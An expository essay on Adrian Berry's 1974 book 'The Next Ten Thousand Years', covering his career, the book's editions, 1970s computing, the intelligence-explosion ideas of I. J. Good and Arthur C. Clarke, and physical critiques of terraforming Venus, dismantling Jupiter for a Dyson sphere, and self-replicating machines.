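# Adrian Berry's "The Next Ten Thousand Years" (1974) and its forecasts of machine intelligence

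## Adrian Berry and the book he published in 1974

*The Next Ten Thousand Years: A Vision of Man's Future in the Universe* is a popular science book by Adrian Berry (1937–2016), a British journalist who spent most of his career at the Telegraph newspapers. It came out in London and New York in 1974. In it, Berry argued that human industry would keep growing, that this growth would carry people to the Moon and the planets, and that their descendants would rebuild the solar system and travel to the stars.

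The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the book a bestseller in its entry *Berry, Adrian*. In its discussion of terraforming, it lists Berry and the astronomer Carl Sagan, who published *The Cosmic Connection* in 1973, among the first popular non-fiction writers to treat the idea seriously. Terraforming means changing a planet's air, temperature and water so that people can live there unprotected. When Berry was writing, a few scientists had also begun to ask what would happen if computers became more intelligent than people, and in 1983 he published a book on that subject, *The Super-Intelligent Machine*.

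### Berry's career

Berry graduated from Christ Church, Oxford, in 1959 with a degree in modern history. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Berry, Adrian M. 1937-* lists the jobs he held afterward. He started as a reporter on the *Walsall Observer*, became a subeditor at the *Birmingham Post*, and spent about a year as a financial analyst at the *Investor's Chronicle*. He then moved to America, where he worked for the *New York Herald Tribune* and, from 1965 to 1967, for *Time* magazine in Los Angeles and Washington, while NASA was preparing to send astronauts to the Moon. From 1968 to 1970, when the first lunar landings took place, he was on the science staff of *The Daily Telegraph* in London.

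Berry was most likely working at the *Sunday Telegraph* when the book came out in 1974. The Encyclopedia.com entry lists him as a journalist there from 1972, with no departure date and no other job before 1977. That year he became science correspondent of *The Daily Telegraph*, the post that most accounts of him mention. He held it until 1996 or 1997 (reference works differ), then became the paper's consulting editor for science. The Berry family owned *The Daily Telegraph* for 60 years, according to a fellow science writer in Sciencebase's *Hand it to Adrian Berry RIP*, and Berry's father, Lord Hartwell, was running it in 1974.

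In 1973, the year before the book appeared, Berry became a fellow of the Royal Astronomical Society, according to a shorter reference entry, *Berry, Adrian M*. The fellowship is open to amateurs as well as professional astronomers. He became a senior fellow only in 1986 of the British Interplanetary Society, a body of engineers and enthusiasts who have promoted spaceflight since the 1930s.

Berry was a populariser by temperament. The Sciencebase piece describes a dinner at which its writer was explaining to him how the molecules of life came to have only one "chirality". Berry asked what the word meant and, when told it meant handedness, said to write "handedness" instead.

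His later books mostly covered the same subjects as his 1974 book. *The Iron Sun* (1977) was about crossing the universe through black holes, which Berry thought engineers could build by collecting an enormous mass of iron in space. *The Next 500 Years* (1995) was a second, shorter-range forecast, in which he expected people to store human personalities on computer disks and transfer them to other brains or to robots. *The Giant Leap* (1999) returned to travel between the stars. In between, he published collections of his *Telegraph* journalism, including *From Apes to Astronauts* (1980), *High Skies and Yellow Rain* (1983) and *Ice with Your Evolution* (1986). He also published an anthology of scientific anecdotes and *Galileo and the Dolphins*, a book of curious true stories from science. His two science fiction novels, *Koyama's Diamond* and *Labyrinth of Lies*, are about political intrigue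 in a planetary system of the far future. He may also have written *The Fourth Reich*, a political thriller that Jonathan Cape, the London publisher of *The Next Ten Thousand Years*, issued in 1965 under the name Martin Hale. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Hale, Martin* lists Berry as its possible author.

### Editions and contents

Cape had published the book by mid-May 1974. Berry inscribed a copy to the novelist Kingsley Amis, dated 14 May, according to the bookseller Counterpoint's listing *NEXT (THE) TEN THOUSAND YEARS*, and the *New Statesman* reviewed the book three days later. A reader reviewing it on ThriftBooks' page for *The Next Ten Thousand Years* gives 1973 as the year of writing, which is consistent with publication in May 1974. In New York, Saturday Review Press published the book and E. P. Dutton distributed it. The *Library Journal* reviewed it in July.

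Cheaper editions followed quickly. The Scientific Book Club offered the Cape text to its members in 1975. Its jacket flap, transcribed in the bibliographic site Author Wars' record of *The Next Ten Thousand Years*, mentions Cape's original price of £2.50. Mentor, a paperback line of New American Library, printed the book in June 1975 at $1.95, according to a second Author Wars record. Coronet published a British paperback, and a bookseller's listing on Biblio dates a copy to 1976. Five editions in about two years, three of them aimed at book-club members or paperback buyers, are good evidence of a popular readership, although none of these records gives sales figures.

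Catalogues differ on the last word of the subtitle. The Australian library consortium CAVAL's record of *The next ten thousand years* gives "universes" for the British edition, published by Cape, while ECU Libraries' record of the American edition, published in New York, gives "universe". But The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives the singular for the Cape edition too, as does Author Wars for the book-club edition, which has the same 224 pages. The singular is more common, and the plural may be a cataloguer's slip that other catalogues copied.

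The argument fills about 184 of those 224 pages. The appendices begin on page 185 and are followed by a glossary, a seven-page bibliography, notes and an index. One appendix, "A do-it-yourself Guide to the Special Theory of Relativity", explains Einstein's theory in less than three pages, and an admirer on ThriftBooks says its mathematics is correct. Berry evidently wanted readers to be able to check some of his reasoning.

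None of these records lists the chapters, so this outline comes from online reviews of the book. Berry began by attacking predictions that the world would run short of energy and raw materials. He then discussed settling the Moon and the planets, taking Venus before Mars because he thought Mars's thin atmosphere would make it more expensive to transform. Algae scattered in the atmosphere of Venus would make it habitable. Later, engineers would take apart Jupiter, and some readers say Saturn too, to supply material for a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of structures around a star that captures most of its light. (The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960 and had a swarm of separate objects in mind.) Because the speed of light limits travel to other stars, Berry suggested that holes in space might serve as short cuts. The closing chapters argued that progress of this kind could not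 be stopped, and their hero was the English philosopher Francis Bacon (1561–1626).

This outline depends on what readers remembered and what caught their attention. The reviewers on Goodreads' page for *The next ten thousand years*, who wrote between 2012 and 2024, also mention smaller things, including flying city states and a space industry that would make vacuum tubes. They sometimes disagree on details, with one remembering a Dyson "ring" and others a sphere. None of the nine people who reviewed the book on the two sites mentions computers more intelligent than people, but the reviews are short, so the book may still have covered the subject.

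### Spaceflight and computing in 1974

The last astronauts to walk on the Moon left it in December 1972. NASA had cancelled the remaining landings, and the final crew of Skylab, its first space station, came home in February 1974. The agency's money for the rest of the decade was going mainly into the space shuttle, which could reach only low Earth orbit. Berry assumed that the cuts after Apollo would be temporary, according to a Goodreads reviewer who counts this among the guesses that aged badly. It was a natural guess at the time, because only twelve years separated the first human spaceflight from the last Moon landing, and someone who had reported on those years had seen progress speed up almost continuously.

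The economic mood was gloomier. Oil prices had roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and from January to March the British government restricted most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The fashionable forecast, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), used a computer model to argue that exponential growth in population and industry would run into the limits of a finite planet within about a century. Exponential growth is growth by a fixed percentage per period, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals. Berry's readers in May 1974 had just lived through what looked like an early version of the shortages he said would not last.

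Computers were themselves a case of exponential growth. Gordon Moore, later a founder of the chip maker Intel, had observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. Most computers were still large machines that belonged to governments, universities and big companies. People often used them by "time-sharing", in which one processor switches between users at separate terminals so quickly that each seems to have it alone. But smaller machines were spreading. *Man and the Computer* (1976), a review in Creative Computing of a book by the mathematician John Kemeny, predicted that minicomputers would soon match the very large computers of the day and work without being tied to a central machine. Intel began to sell the 8080, the processor later used in the first successful home computer kit, in the spring of 1974.

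These machines were very good at arithmetic and record-keeping. They ran payrolls, booked airline seats and forecast the weather, and a computer with about 4 kilobytes of working memory had helped to steer Apollo to the Moon. They did much worse at tasks that people find easy. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Terry Winograd had written a program, SHRDLU, that obeyed typed English commands, such as to put one block on top of another, and could answer questions about what it had done. The blocks were simulated, and SHRDLU could discuss nothing else. A robot at Edinburgh University, Freddy, could pick the parts of a wooden toy car out of a heap and assemble them once its operators had shown it the parts. The best chess programs played like competent amateurs. In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy had bet several researchers that no program would beat him in a match within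 ten years, and he won. No computer of 1974 could follow ordinary conversation on an open subject or find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen.

In 1973, the year before Berry's book appeared, the Science Research Council, which funded much of Britain's research in artificial intelligence, published a report on the field that it had commissioned from an outsider, the applied mathematician James Lighthill. Lighthill saw value in using computers to automate particular industrial tasks and to model the brain. But he judged that the work meant to join the two, the building of general-purpose robots, had fallen far short of its promises. He gave a technical reason, the "combinatorial explosion". When a program solves a problem by searching through possible moves, the number of moves rises so steeply as the problem grows that a method which works on a table of toy blocks can fail completely in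 a real room. Donald Michie, who led the Edinburgh work, argued against Lighthill in a debate that the BBC televised, as did the American computer scientist John McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. Lighthill's view carried more weight with funders, and British funding for the field shrank.

A forecast of machines cleverer than people went against expert opinion in Britain in 1974, or at least against the expert opinion that had official backing. But it had a respectable source in the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In 1965 Good had written about an "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work (definition reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). He expected the first such machine to set off an "intelligence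 explosion", a rapid rise in ability that would begin once machines could design better machines.

A self-reproducing machine makes working copies of itself from raw materials, and those copies make more, so their number grows exponentially for as long as the materials last. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such a machine in the late 1940s. People who wanted to rebuild a planet would need to send only one. Freitas (1985), in *Terraforming Mars and Venus Using Machine Self-Replicating Systems (SRS)*, proposed starting with a small "seed" unit and contrasted this approach with earlier schemes that relied on explosives, orbital engineering or living things. Berry's scheme for Venus relied on living things, namely algae. They would also multiply without help from Earth, but their work would be chemical, and nobody would have to build a machine that could think.

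## Berry's forecast of machines more intelligent than people

Online reviewers of *The Next Ten Thousand Years* do not mention a forecast of machines more intelligent than people, so it is uncertain whether the book contains one. It is also uncertain when Berry thought machines might overtake people, how he thought it would happen, and whether he liked the prospect.

The nearest thing to evidence in Berry's own words is a passage from the last chapter that a reader copied out on Goodreads. The passage is about political resistance to technology and does not mention computers. In it, Berry wrote of a "long-term trend towards ever greater mechanisation". He thought that Francis Bacon had strengthened this trend and that its enemies could delay it but never stop it. Someone who believed this might well have expected machines to take over thinking, as they had taken over weaving and ploughing.

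Another reader on the site, Terence, called the book a dispassionate look at "Earth's future" because "Berry has no problem contemplating the end of human life". This is one reader's impression, posted in 2024, of a book he remembered reading as a child. He did not say what Berry thought would end human life. Over ten thousand years, it could be war, a natural disaster, evolution into another species or replacement by machines.

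Berry could easily have known the argument that machines would overtake people, which I. J. Good published in 1965 and Arthur C. Clarke retold in *Playboy* in 1968. The bibliography of Berry's book would show whether he listed either of them, but library catalogues record only its page numbers, so there is no basis yet for calling Good or Clarke an influence on the book.

### Good's intelligence explosion

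James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good came to the idea through artificial neural networks. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that brains learn by strengthening the connections between neurons that are active together. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used this principle in 1957 in the Perceptron, a network of simulated neurons that ran on an IBM computer and learned to recognise simple visual patterns. IBM asked Good to evaluate it, and he concluded that such networks were as likely as conventional programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

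Good had the main idea by 1959, when he wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could use a sufficiently good machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought the machines could create a utopia or exterminate the human race, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

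The better-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes people at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than its own designers and should be able to produce a machine more intelligent than itself. That machine would be a better designer still, and could do the same again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

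Good attached a condition to that last sentence. The machine had to be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Barrat says people almost always leave this condition out when they quote the sentence, and organism.earth's collection of Good's sayings, for example, stops just before it. The condition means that Good expected people to rely on the machine to tell them how to control it, rather than work it out for themselves. But that advice is worth having only if the machine is already inclined to be honest.

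Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Electronic components might run a million times faster than the brain's, but the brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. Good therefore expected the machine to be "ultraparallel" and to contain a vast amount of artificial neural circuitry. He spent much of his paper on a theory, based on Hebb's work, of how groups of neurons could represent meaning. He declined to guess how later machines would work, because other machines would design them.

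Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat connects this with the problems that worried Good in the 1960s, such as war, pollution and the nuclear arms race, and with his experience at Bletchley Park, where early computers had helped to defeat Germany. Five years later, *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) gave more space to the risks. Good still expected the machine within a few decades, but he suggested that people start an association to deal with its dangers. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant for many years, told Barrat that Good eventually changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. He still thought it possible, but in a 1998 note about his life he suspected that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction".

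Novelists had the basic idea before Good. *The Next Evolution*, Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, describes stories by S. Fowler Wright, John W. Campbell and Philip K. Dick in which machines that design themselves evolve faster and faster. Good turned the idea into a short argument with a definition, a date and a condition, and published it where computer scientists would read it.

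### Clarke's version for a general audience

In December 1968, the British science fiction writer Clarke brought Good's argument to a much larger public with *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay in *Playboy*. He rejected the view that machines could never think, arguing that the brain was itself a machine. Even if it worked in some special way, he added, engineers might match its abilities by other means, just as aeroplanes fly better than birds without resembling them.

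He did not exaggerate what computers could do. As he wrote, a computer in California was playing chess against one in Moscow, and both were playing so badly that he ruled out human help. A program called Doctor had conducted psychiatric interviews, and 60 percent of the patients refused to believe afterward that they had been talking to a computer. Clarke thought this mainly showed how little intelligence most conversation requires. He conceded that the programs of 1968 were soon recognizable as machines in unrestricted conversation.

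Good's 1965 account of the explosion began with a machine already far better than any human designer, but Clarke thought the explosion would begin as soon as machines became intelligent at all, because they would then rapidly improve themselves. He expected the merely intelligent machine to give way to the ultraintelligent one within "a very few generations" of computers, each perhaps lasting only a few months. Clarke's claim is bolder, because a machine only as clever as one good engineer would be no more able than that engineer to design a better computer alone.

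Clarke was vaguer than Good about the date. He described ultraintelligent machines as "just below our horizon" and thought many people then alive might see a world of "full unemployment". He expected that, well before the late twenty-first century, even superior people would be unable to sell their mental abilities, and the last human jobs would be practical ones such as gardening, fishing and construction. People might face competition from specially bred apes even for these jobs.

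Clarke gave far more attention than Good to how people would live afterward. The human population might fall to about a million, living in mobile homes scattered over a planet that had mostly returned to wilderness. The machines would have their own culture in the deep sea or in orbit, and would share all their knowledge with people, who might not understand much of it. Clarke compared these people to the Amish, who farm successfully in Pennsylvania while rejecting much of the society around them. He thought the arrangement could be stable for many centuries. Eventually the machines might leave for the stars, and people would have to run the solar system again, somewhat reluctantly.

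Clarke also wrote about the danger of such machines in his *Playboy* essay. Good had compared building an ultraintelligent machine to playing with fire, which had once helped people to keep "the other animals at bay". Clarke replied that this time people might be the other animals. He quoted Good's line about the last invention but left out the condition that the machine be docile, and he proposed no way to control it. He recommended education as a safeguard, since it would give people something to do. He wanted everyone on Earth to reach the level of an average college graduate within 50 years, and thought that otherwise humanity had little chance of surviving to 2200.

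Good and Clarke agreed that machines would surpass people by improving themselves, but they expected different results. Good hoped that the machine would rescue civilisation, and Clarke expected it to make most human effort unnecessary. Berry's position cannot be compared with theirs confidently because it is unclear whether Terence's remark refers to machines. If it does, Berry was calmer than either of them about a future without people, since even Clarke wanted to keep a million. Otherwise, only a general belief in mechanisation is left to compare.

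### Whether better designers would keep speeding up

The first step in Good's argument is fairly secure. If people can build a machine far better than they are at designing machines, it should be able to improve on their design. The later steps are less secure because Good did not say how large each improvement would be or how long it would take.

The claim that each machine can design a better one is consistent with very different rates of progress. If the first machine needs a year to design its successor, and each later machine needs half as long as the one before, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds two years however many generations there are. This is an explosion in the strongest sense, and something physical would have to stop it. If instead every generation takes a year and is 10 percent better than the last, ability grows exponentially, doubling about every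 seven years, which is fast but not obviously an explosion. If the first improvement adds 10 percent of the original machine's ability, the second 5 percent, the third 2.5 percent and so on, each machine is still better than its designer, but none is ever more than 20 percent better than the first.

A simple equation covers the general case. Let *I* be the machines' ability at design, and let it grow at the rate

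d*I*/d*t* = *cI*^*p*

where *c* is a positive constant. The exponent *p* combines two effects: better designers work faster, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find. If *p* is greater than 1, ability becomes infinite after a finite time, so the equation must fail before then. If *p* equals 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is less than 1, ability continues to rise but its percentage growth slows. Good's conclusion needs *p* to stay at 1 or above for long enough to leave people far behind. Nothing in his definition of an ultraintelligent machine guarantees this, and it is a question about engineering that only experience can answer.

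The value of *p* might be low, partly because of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described in 1973. A machine that can search twice as many designs may find only a slightly better one. Design is also only part of the work, since engineers have to manufacture chips, build computers and test them. If a new generation takes nine months to design and three months to make, even an infinitely fast designer can shorten the cycle only from twelve months to three. Clarke's generations of a few months would need very quick factories. A machine could avoid some of this delay by improving its own program instead of its hardware, but it would still need computer time to test the changes.

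Good also compared the machine with the cleverest individual, but thousands of specialists design a modern computer, using tools and knowledge built up by many others. A machine could outdo each of them and still be slower than all of them together. The natural reply is that people can copy a program. Once one machine can do the work of a first-rate engineer, its owners can run a thousand copies if they can afford the computers, and the copies will not need years of training. I find this convincing on the point about numbers, but it means that the speed of the explosion depends on the supply of hardware.

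Later forecasters based their arguments mainly on hardware. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that computers were about a million times less powerful than the human brain, and thought that engineers could close the gap in ten years. A factor of a million is about 20 doublings, so computer power would have to double every six months. At the yearly doubling that Moore had observed, it would take 20 years, unless people also built much larger and more expensive machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge also relied on hardware trends in *Technological Singularity* (1993), and predicted intelligence greater than human within 30 years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Faster hardware makes an intelligent machine easier to build, but people would still have to work out how to program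 it.

### What Berry wrote later

Berry had certainly taken up the subject by 1983, when Cape published his *The super-intelligent machine: An Electronic Odyssey* in London. The book has 182 pages, including a five-page bibliography, and librarians classified it under computing and artificial intelligence. He may have been expanding on a passage in his earlier book, or he may have become interested in the years between, when the microprocessor put computers into homes and offices. Neither book's argument is on record, so it is impossible to say what he predicted in the later book, or what he kept and changed from the earlier one.

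His opinion in the 1990s is a little clearer. The publisher's description of Berry's *The Next 500 Years* lists among its predictions a generation of super-intelligent robots "that may replace human beings", so Berry did eventually consider that possibility. But the wording is the publisher's, and the book came out 21 years after *The Next Ten Thousand Years*, so it would be a mistake to use it to explain Terence's remark about the end of human life.

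The twentieth century ended without the ultraintelligent machine that Good forecast, and in December 2026 there is still no machine that far surpasses people at every kind of intellectual work. Vinge's deadline is about four years away. The best AI systems are better than most specialists at some intellectual tasks, including parts of research mathematics, but they remain unreliable at much of the ordinary work of skilled professionals. AI companies already use them to help develop their successors, so something like the first step of Good's argument has begun, though people still direct much of the work. Good's guess about how such machines would be built was more accurate. Today's leading systems are very large artificial neural networks running on hardware that does a huge number of calculations in parallel.

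## Berry's plans for the planets and the physical objections

Readers of *The Next Ten Thousand Years* mostly remember its plans to make Venus habitable with algae and to take Jupiter apart to build a Dyson sphere. Berry did not invent either idea. The algae plan would fail because of basic chemistry. Dismantling Jupiter would break no law of physics, but it would take the Sun's entire energy output for centuries, and Jupiter contains too little solid material for the sphere that Freeman Dyson described.

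### Seeding Venus with algae

Novelists wrote about making Venus habitable before scientists considered it. In Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), people use electricity to split the water in the planet's oceans and release oxygen, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Terraforming*. Carl Sagan suggested in 1961 that algae in the clouds could produce the oxygen instead. Landis (1996), in *Books on terraforming?*, counts this as the first scientific discussion of terraforming.

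The atmosphere of Venus is nearly all carbon dioxide. It presses on the ground about 90 times as hard as Earth's air does, and it traps so much heat that the surface is at about 460 °C. But some 50 kilometres up, among clouds of sulphuric acid, the temperature and pressure are close to those on Earth, and very hardy algae might float there. Algae live by photosynthesis, which uses sunlight to turn carbon dioxide and water into sugars and oxygen:

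CO₂ + H₂O → CH₂O + O₂

Here CH₂O stands for one unit of a sugar. As the algae multiplied, they would remove carbon dioxide from the air, the planet would trap less heat, and oxygen would build up. People would have to supply only the first batch of algae, so the scheme looked cheap.

The main objection is that, by this equation, every molecule of carbon dioxide uses up a molecule of water, and Venus has hardly any water. Its atmosphere has a mass of about 4.7 × 10²⁰ kg, so the algae would need about 1.9 × 10²⁰ kg of water, roughly a seventh of what is in Earth's oceans. Water vapour makes up only about 30 parts per million of the atmosphere, which is some 30,000 times too little. A reader on Goodreads complained in 2013 that Berry had forgotten that photosynthesis needs water.

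Even if the algae could reuse the same water, the scheme would not produce breathable air. Dead cells would sink into hotter air and break down into carbon and water vapour, and the vapour could rise back to the clouds. But the carbon would then lie on a surface at 460 °C under air that contained more and more oxygen, so it would burn and turn back into carbon dioxide. If the carbon somehow stayed buried, the algae would leave behind an atmosphere of oxygen at about 60 times the pressure of Earth's air, which nobody could breathe.

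Berry had less excuse than Sagan, who had good reason in 1961 to think Venus was much more like Earth, as astronomers then did. Soviet landers had since measured the surface temperature in 1970 and the pressure in 1972, though nobody yet knew how dry the planet was. Landis, a physicist at a NASA research centre, complained in the 1990s that Berry and other science journalists had "continued to plug" the algae idea long after better data came in, but he did not cite a particular article by Berry.

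The British writer Martyn Fogg worked out a replacement plan in *The terraforming of Venus* (Fogg, 1987). He concluded that microbes alone could not make Venus habitable and that engineers would have to import enormous quantities of hydrogen from elsewhere in the solar system. They would also have to make the planet spin faster, since Venus takes 243 Earth days to turn once. Fogg estimated that the project would take 16,500 years. If it began in AD 2500, no settlers could arrive before AD 19,000, about 7,000 years after the end of Berry's forecast.

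In his later textbook, which Landis reviewed, Fogg estimates that photosynthesis would take between 11,000 and 1.1 million years to remove the carbon dioxide from Venus's atmosphere, even if biologists could design suitable organisms. His estimates suggest that Mars would be much easier to transform. Simple microbes and algae might survive there after about 200 years of work, and people might be able to breathe the air after up to 7,000 years. Landis thought Fogg was too confident that Mars had enough nitrogen. Even so, Berry was probably wrong to put Venus first, since engineers would find it easier to add air to Mars than to remove most of the air from Venus.

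### Dismantling Jupiter

Jupiter has plenty of the hydrogen that Venus lacks. The algae would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ kg of it, roughly a hundred-millionth of Jupiter's mass. But Berry wanted to use the whole planet as building material, an idea that goes back to Dyson.

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Dyson advised astronomers on how to find intelligent life around other stars. He reasoned that any civilisation they detected would probably be millions of years old and would have expanded until it ran short of matter and energy. He used our solar system as a model. The Sun gives out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and the largest supply of matter outside it is Jupiter, at about 2 × 10²⁷ kg. If a civilisation's industry grew by 1 percent a year, it would be a trillion times larger after about 3,000 years and could then use both.

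Dyson estimated that taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would need about 10³⁷ joules, which the Sun radiates in 800 years. He did not show his working, but a simple calculation gives a rough check. Pulling a uniform ball of mass *M* and radius *R* apart against its own gravity takes 3*GM*²/5*R*, where *G* is the gravitational constant. For Jupiter this is about 2 × 10³⁶ joules, or 160 years of the Sun's output. Dyson's figure is about five times higher, which leaves some energy for waste and for moving the material into place.

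He then imagined spreading the material over a sphere around the Sun at twice Earth's distance. The sphere would have an area of about 1.1 × 10²⁴ square metres, so each square centimetre would get nearly 200 grams, a layer two to three metres thick. Dyson thought people could live comfortably on such a shell and that it could hold all the machinery needed to use the sunlight.

Some later accounts keep the shell's thickness but change its distance from the Sun. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*, for example, puts the two-to-three-metre shell at Earth's distance. A sphere there has a quarter of the area of one twice as far out, so the same material would make a layer of about 700 grams per square centimetre, at least seven metres thick if it were as dense as water. A closed shell at Earth's distance would also be too hot, settling at about 120 °C, compared with about 5 °C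 at twice the distance.

A solid shell would collapse because the Sun's gravity would compress it with a stress of *GM*ρ/2*r*, where *M* is now the Sun's mass, ρ the density of the shell and *r* its radius. Even for a material as light as water, the stress at Dyson's distance is about 2 × 10¹¹ pascals, roughly a hundred times what the strongest steels can bear. A shell strong enough to survive could still drift into the Sun after a collision, because the Sun exerts no overall pull on a uniform sphere around it and so would not bring it back into place. A swarm of separate objects, each in its own orbit, avoids both problems.

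The composition of Jupiter is a harder problem, and Dyson did not discuss it. About nine-tenths of the planet is hydrogen and helium, which are gases at any temperature people could live in. If a tenth of the planet is rock, metal, carbon and other useful material, Dyson's layer shrinks from two or three metres to 20 or 30 centimetres. A layer that thin could still hold many solar collectors, but it would be poor ground to live on. Builders could fuse the hydrogen into heavier elements, but this would need an industry far beyond anything in Dyson's paper.

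Dyson said he was describing what might have happened in other solar systems, not predicting what would happen in ours. He weakened this disclaimer later in the paper by writing that any intelligent species should end up living around its star in this way within a few thousand years of industrializing. Berry went further and forecast that humans would do so.

Astronomers have since looked for Dyson spheres. A sphere that hid its star would radiate as much power as the star, but in the infrared. Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, searched data from an infrared satellite that had surveyed 96 percent of the sky in 1983. The satellite could have detected a sphere as luminous as the Sun out to about 1,000 light years, a region with around a million Sun-like stars. Very few candidates passed his tests, and these were ambiguous because old stars wrapped in dust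 look much the same. The result is only weak evidence against the idea that industrial growth naturally ends in a Dyson sphere, since there may be no other civilisations nearby.

Other forecasters still expect people to build on this scale. Project Dyson (2026) describes work by Jonathan Jiang and Prithwis Das, who applied machine learning to global energy data and projected that, between 3200 and 3500, humanity would have structures for harnessing a star's energy. To use all the Sun's output by then, people would have to increase their energy use by more than 2 percent a year for over a thousand years.

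### Machines that build machines

Berry's Jupiter project also needs enormous labour. People now extract about 10¹⁴ kg of material from the Earth each year. At that rate, processing Jupiter would take over a thousand times the present age of the universe. The workforce must therefore multiply, and self-reproducing machines could multiply much faster than people.

Von Neumann presented his theory of self-reproducing machines in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1948 and 1949, according to The Debrief. A machine seems to need a complete description of itself to make a copy, but that description would have to include a description of itself, and so on for ever. Von Neumann solved this by using the same instructions in two ways. The machine first follows them to build a new machine, then copies them without interpreting them and puts the copy in the new machine. Biologists later discovered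 that living cells use their DNA in much the same way.

The idea of self-replicating machines was in circulation when Berry was writing. According to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of the subject, the physicist J. D. Bernal had imagined spacecraft that reproduce as early as 1929. In 1974, the year of Berry's book, the computer scientist Michael Arbib suggested that a civilisation could explore by sending out machines that copied themselves each time they travelled a fixed distance. Dyson had applied the idea to terraforming by about 1970. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces his story of machines that multiply on Enceladus, a moon of Saturn, and send its ice to Mars. The ice falls as meteors, warms the planet and brings rain for the first time in a billion years.

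Berry's plan to take Jupiter apart could have relied on such machines, but none of the readers who describe his book mentions them. It is unclear whether he said who or what would do the work.

By 1980, a NASA summer study had sketched a factory for the Moon that would build a copy of itself in a year. It would have a mass of 100 tonnes and a one-megawatt power supply. The group thought a crash programme could produce one in 20 years, but nobody has built one. Freitas used this design in a plan for Venus that needs no algae. One machine would multiply on a large asteroid and steer it into the planet, blasting away the atmosphere. Another would make a sunshade from lunar material. After about 300 years of cooling, a third would land on Venus, make 59 billion copies of itself in 26 years and spend 134 years extracting oxygen from the rocks. Freitas estimated that the project would take 500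 to 600 years, a small fraction of Fogg's estimate. However, he chose the size of the asteroid by assuming that all the energy of the impact would go into removing the atmosphere.

Freitas also calculated that such machines could turn all of Jupiter into machinery in 52 years. This was a theoretical minimum that ignored crowding, transport and the planet's heat, among other things, and he acknowledged that the actual time might be ten to a hundred times longer.

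The energy supply alone accounts for most of that difference. The following calculation uses these writers' figures but is not from any of them, and it ignores that Jupiter is mostly gas. Jupiter has about 1.9 × 10²² times the mass of a 100-tonne machine, and log₂(1.9 × 10²²) is about 74. If every machine makes one copy a year, 74 doublings take 74 years. (Freitas got 52 years by having all the machines work together on each new one, so that it could start work sooner.) But in the last year the machines would have to process half of Jupiter, which would take 400 times the power of the Sun on Dyson's figure of 10³⁷ joules for the whole planet.

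Even with all the Sun's output, the machines could process only about an eight-hundredth of Jupiter in a year. They could keep doubling annually for about 65 years, by which time they would have used about a five-hundredth of the planet. The remaining nine doublings would take almost 800 years. Copying themselves in six months instead of a year would save only about 30 of the roughly 860 years. The early doublings would also need a more powerful machine than NASA's, which at one megawatt would take about 17 years to supply the energy to lift another 100 tonnes out of Jupiter.

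A smaller planet would be a much better place to start. *Eternity in six hours* (2012), which thequantummilkman discusses in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, proposes taking Mercury apart instead. Machines would launch material from the surface to make solar collectors, which would power further launches. By the same formula as for Jupiter, pulling Mercury apart takes about 2 × 10³⁰ joules, or less than an hour and a half of the Sun's output. Mercury is also rock and metal, so the builders could use most of what they dug up.

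### Whether the projects need machines more intelligent than people

None of this work obviously requires a machine more intelligent than a person. Algae multiply without thinking, and von Neumann's machine only follows instructions. At Dyson's growth rate of 1 percent a year, people would have about 3,000 years to build up their industry, which is well within Berry's ten thousand.

Simple automation would not be enough, however. By the end, there would be about 2 × 10²² machines at Jupiter. If ten billion people did nothing but supervise them, each would be responsible for two trillion. Radio signals also take more than half an hour to get from Earth to Jupiter, so the machines would have to find ore, diagnose faults and repair one another on their own. The NASA study's factory was likewise meant to be independent of Earth for information as well as for materials and energy. Berry's plan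 calls for machines as capable as skilled technicians, which were a very distant prospect in 1974, but it does not require Good's ultraintelligent machine.

An ultraintelligent machine could still make a large difference if it recognized that using Jupiter was a bad plan. People have already worked out that using Mercury instead would cut the energy needed by a factor of about a million, and a better designer might find other savings of this kind. The machine could not reduce the energy needed to lift Jupiter's material out of its gravity, and saving a few years on the design of the first factory would hardly matter in a project that lasts for centuries.

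Machine intelligence could also change the sphere's purpose. Robert Bradbury, an American writer on technology, cited Berry in *Matrioshka Brains*, a 1999 manuscript. He had been developing its main idea since late 1997, when he took part in discussions of "Jupiter brains", according to *Robert J. Bradbury*, a short biography. A Matrioshka brain is a computer built around a star. It consists of several Dyson spheres, one inside another, like the Russian nesting dolls it is named after. The innermost sphere absorbs the star's light, uses it to compute and gives off waste heat, which powers the next sphere out. Each sphere is cooler than the one inside it, and the series ends when the heat is too weak to be worth using.

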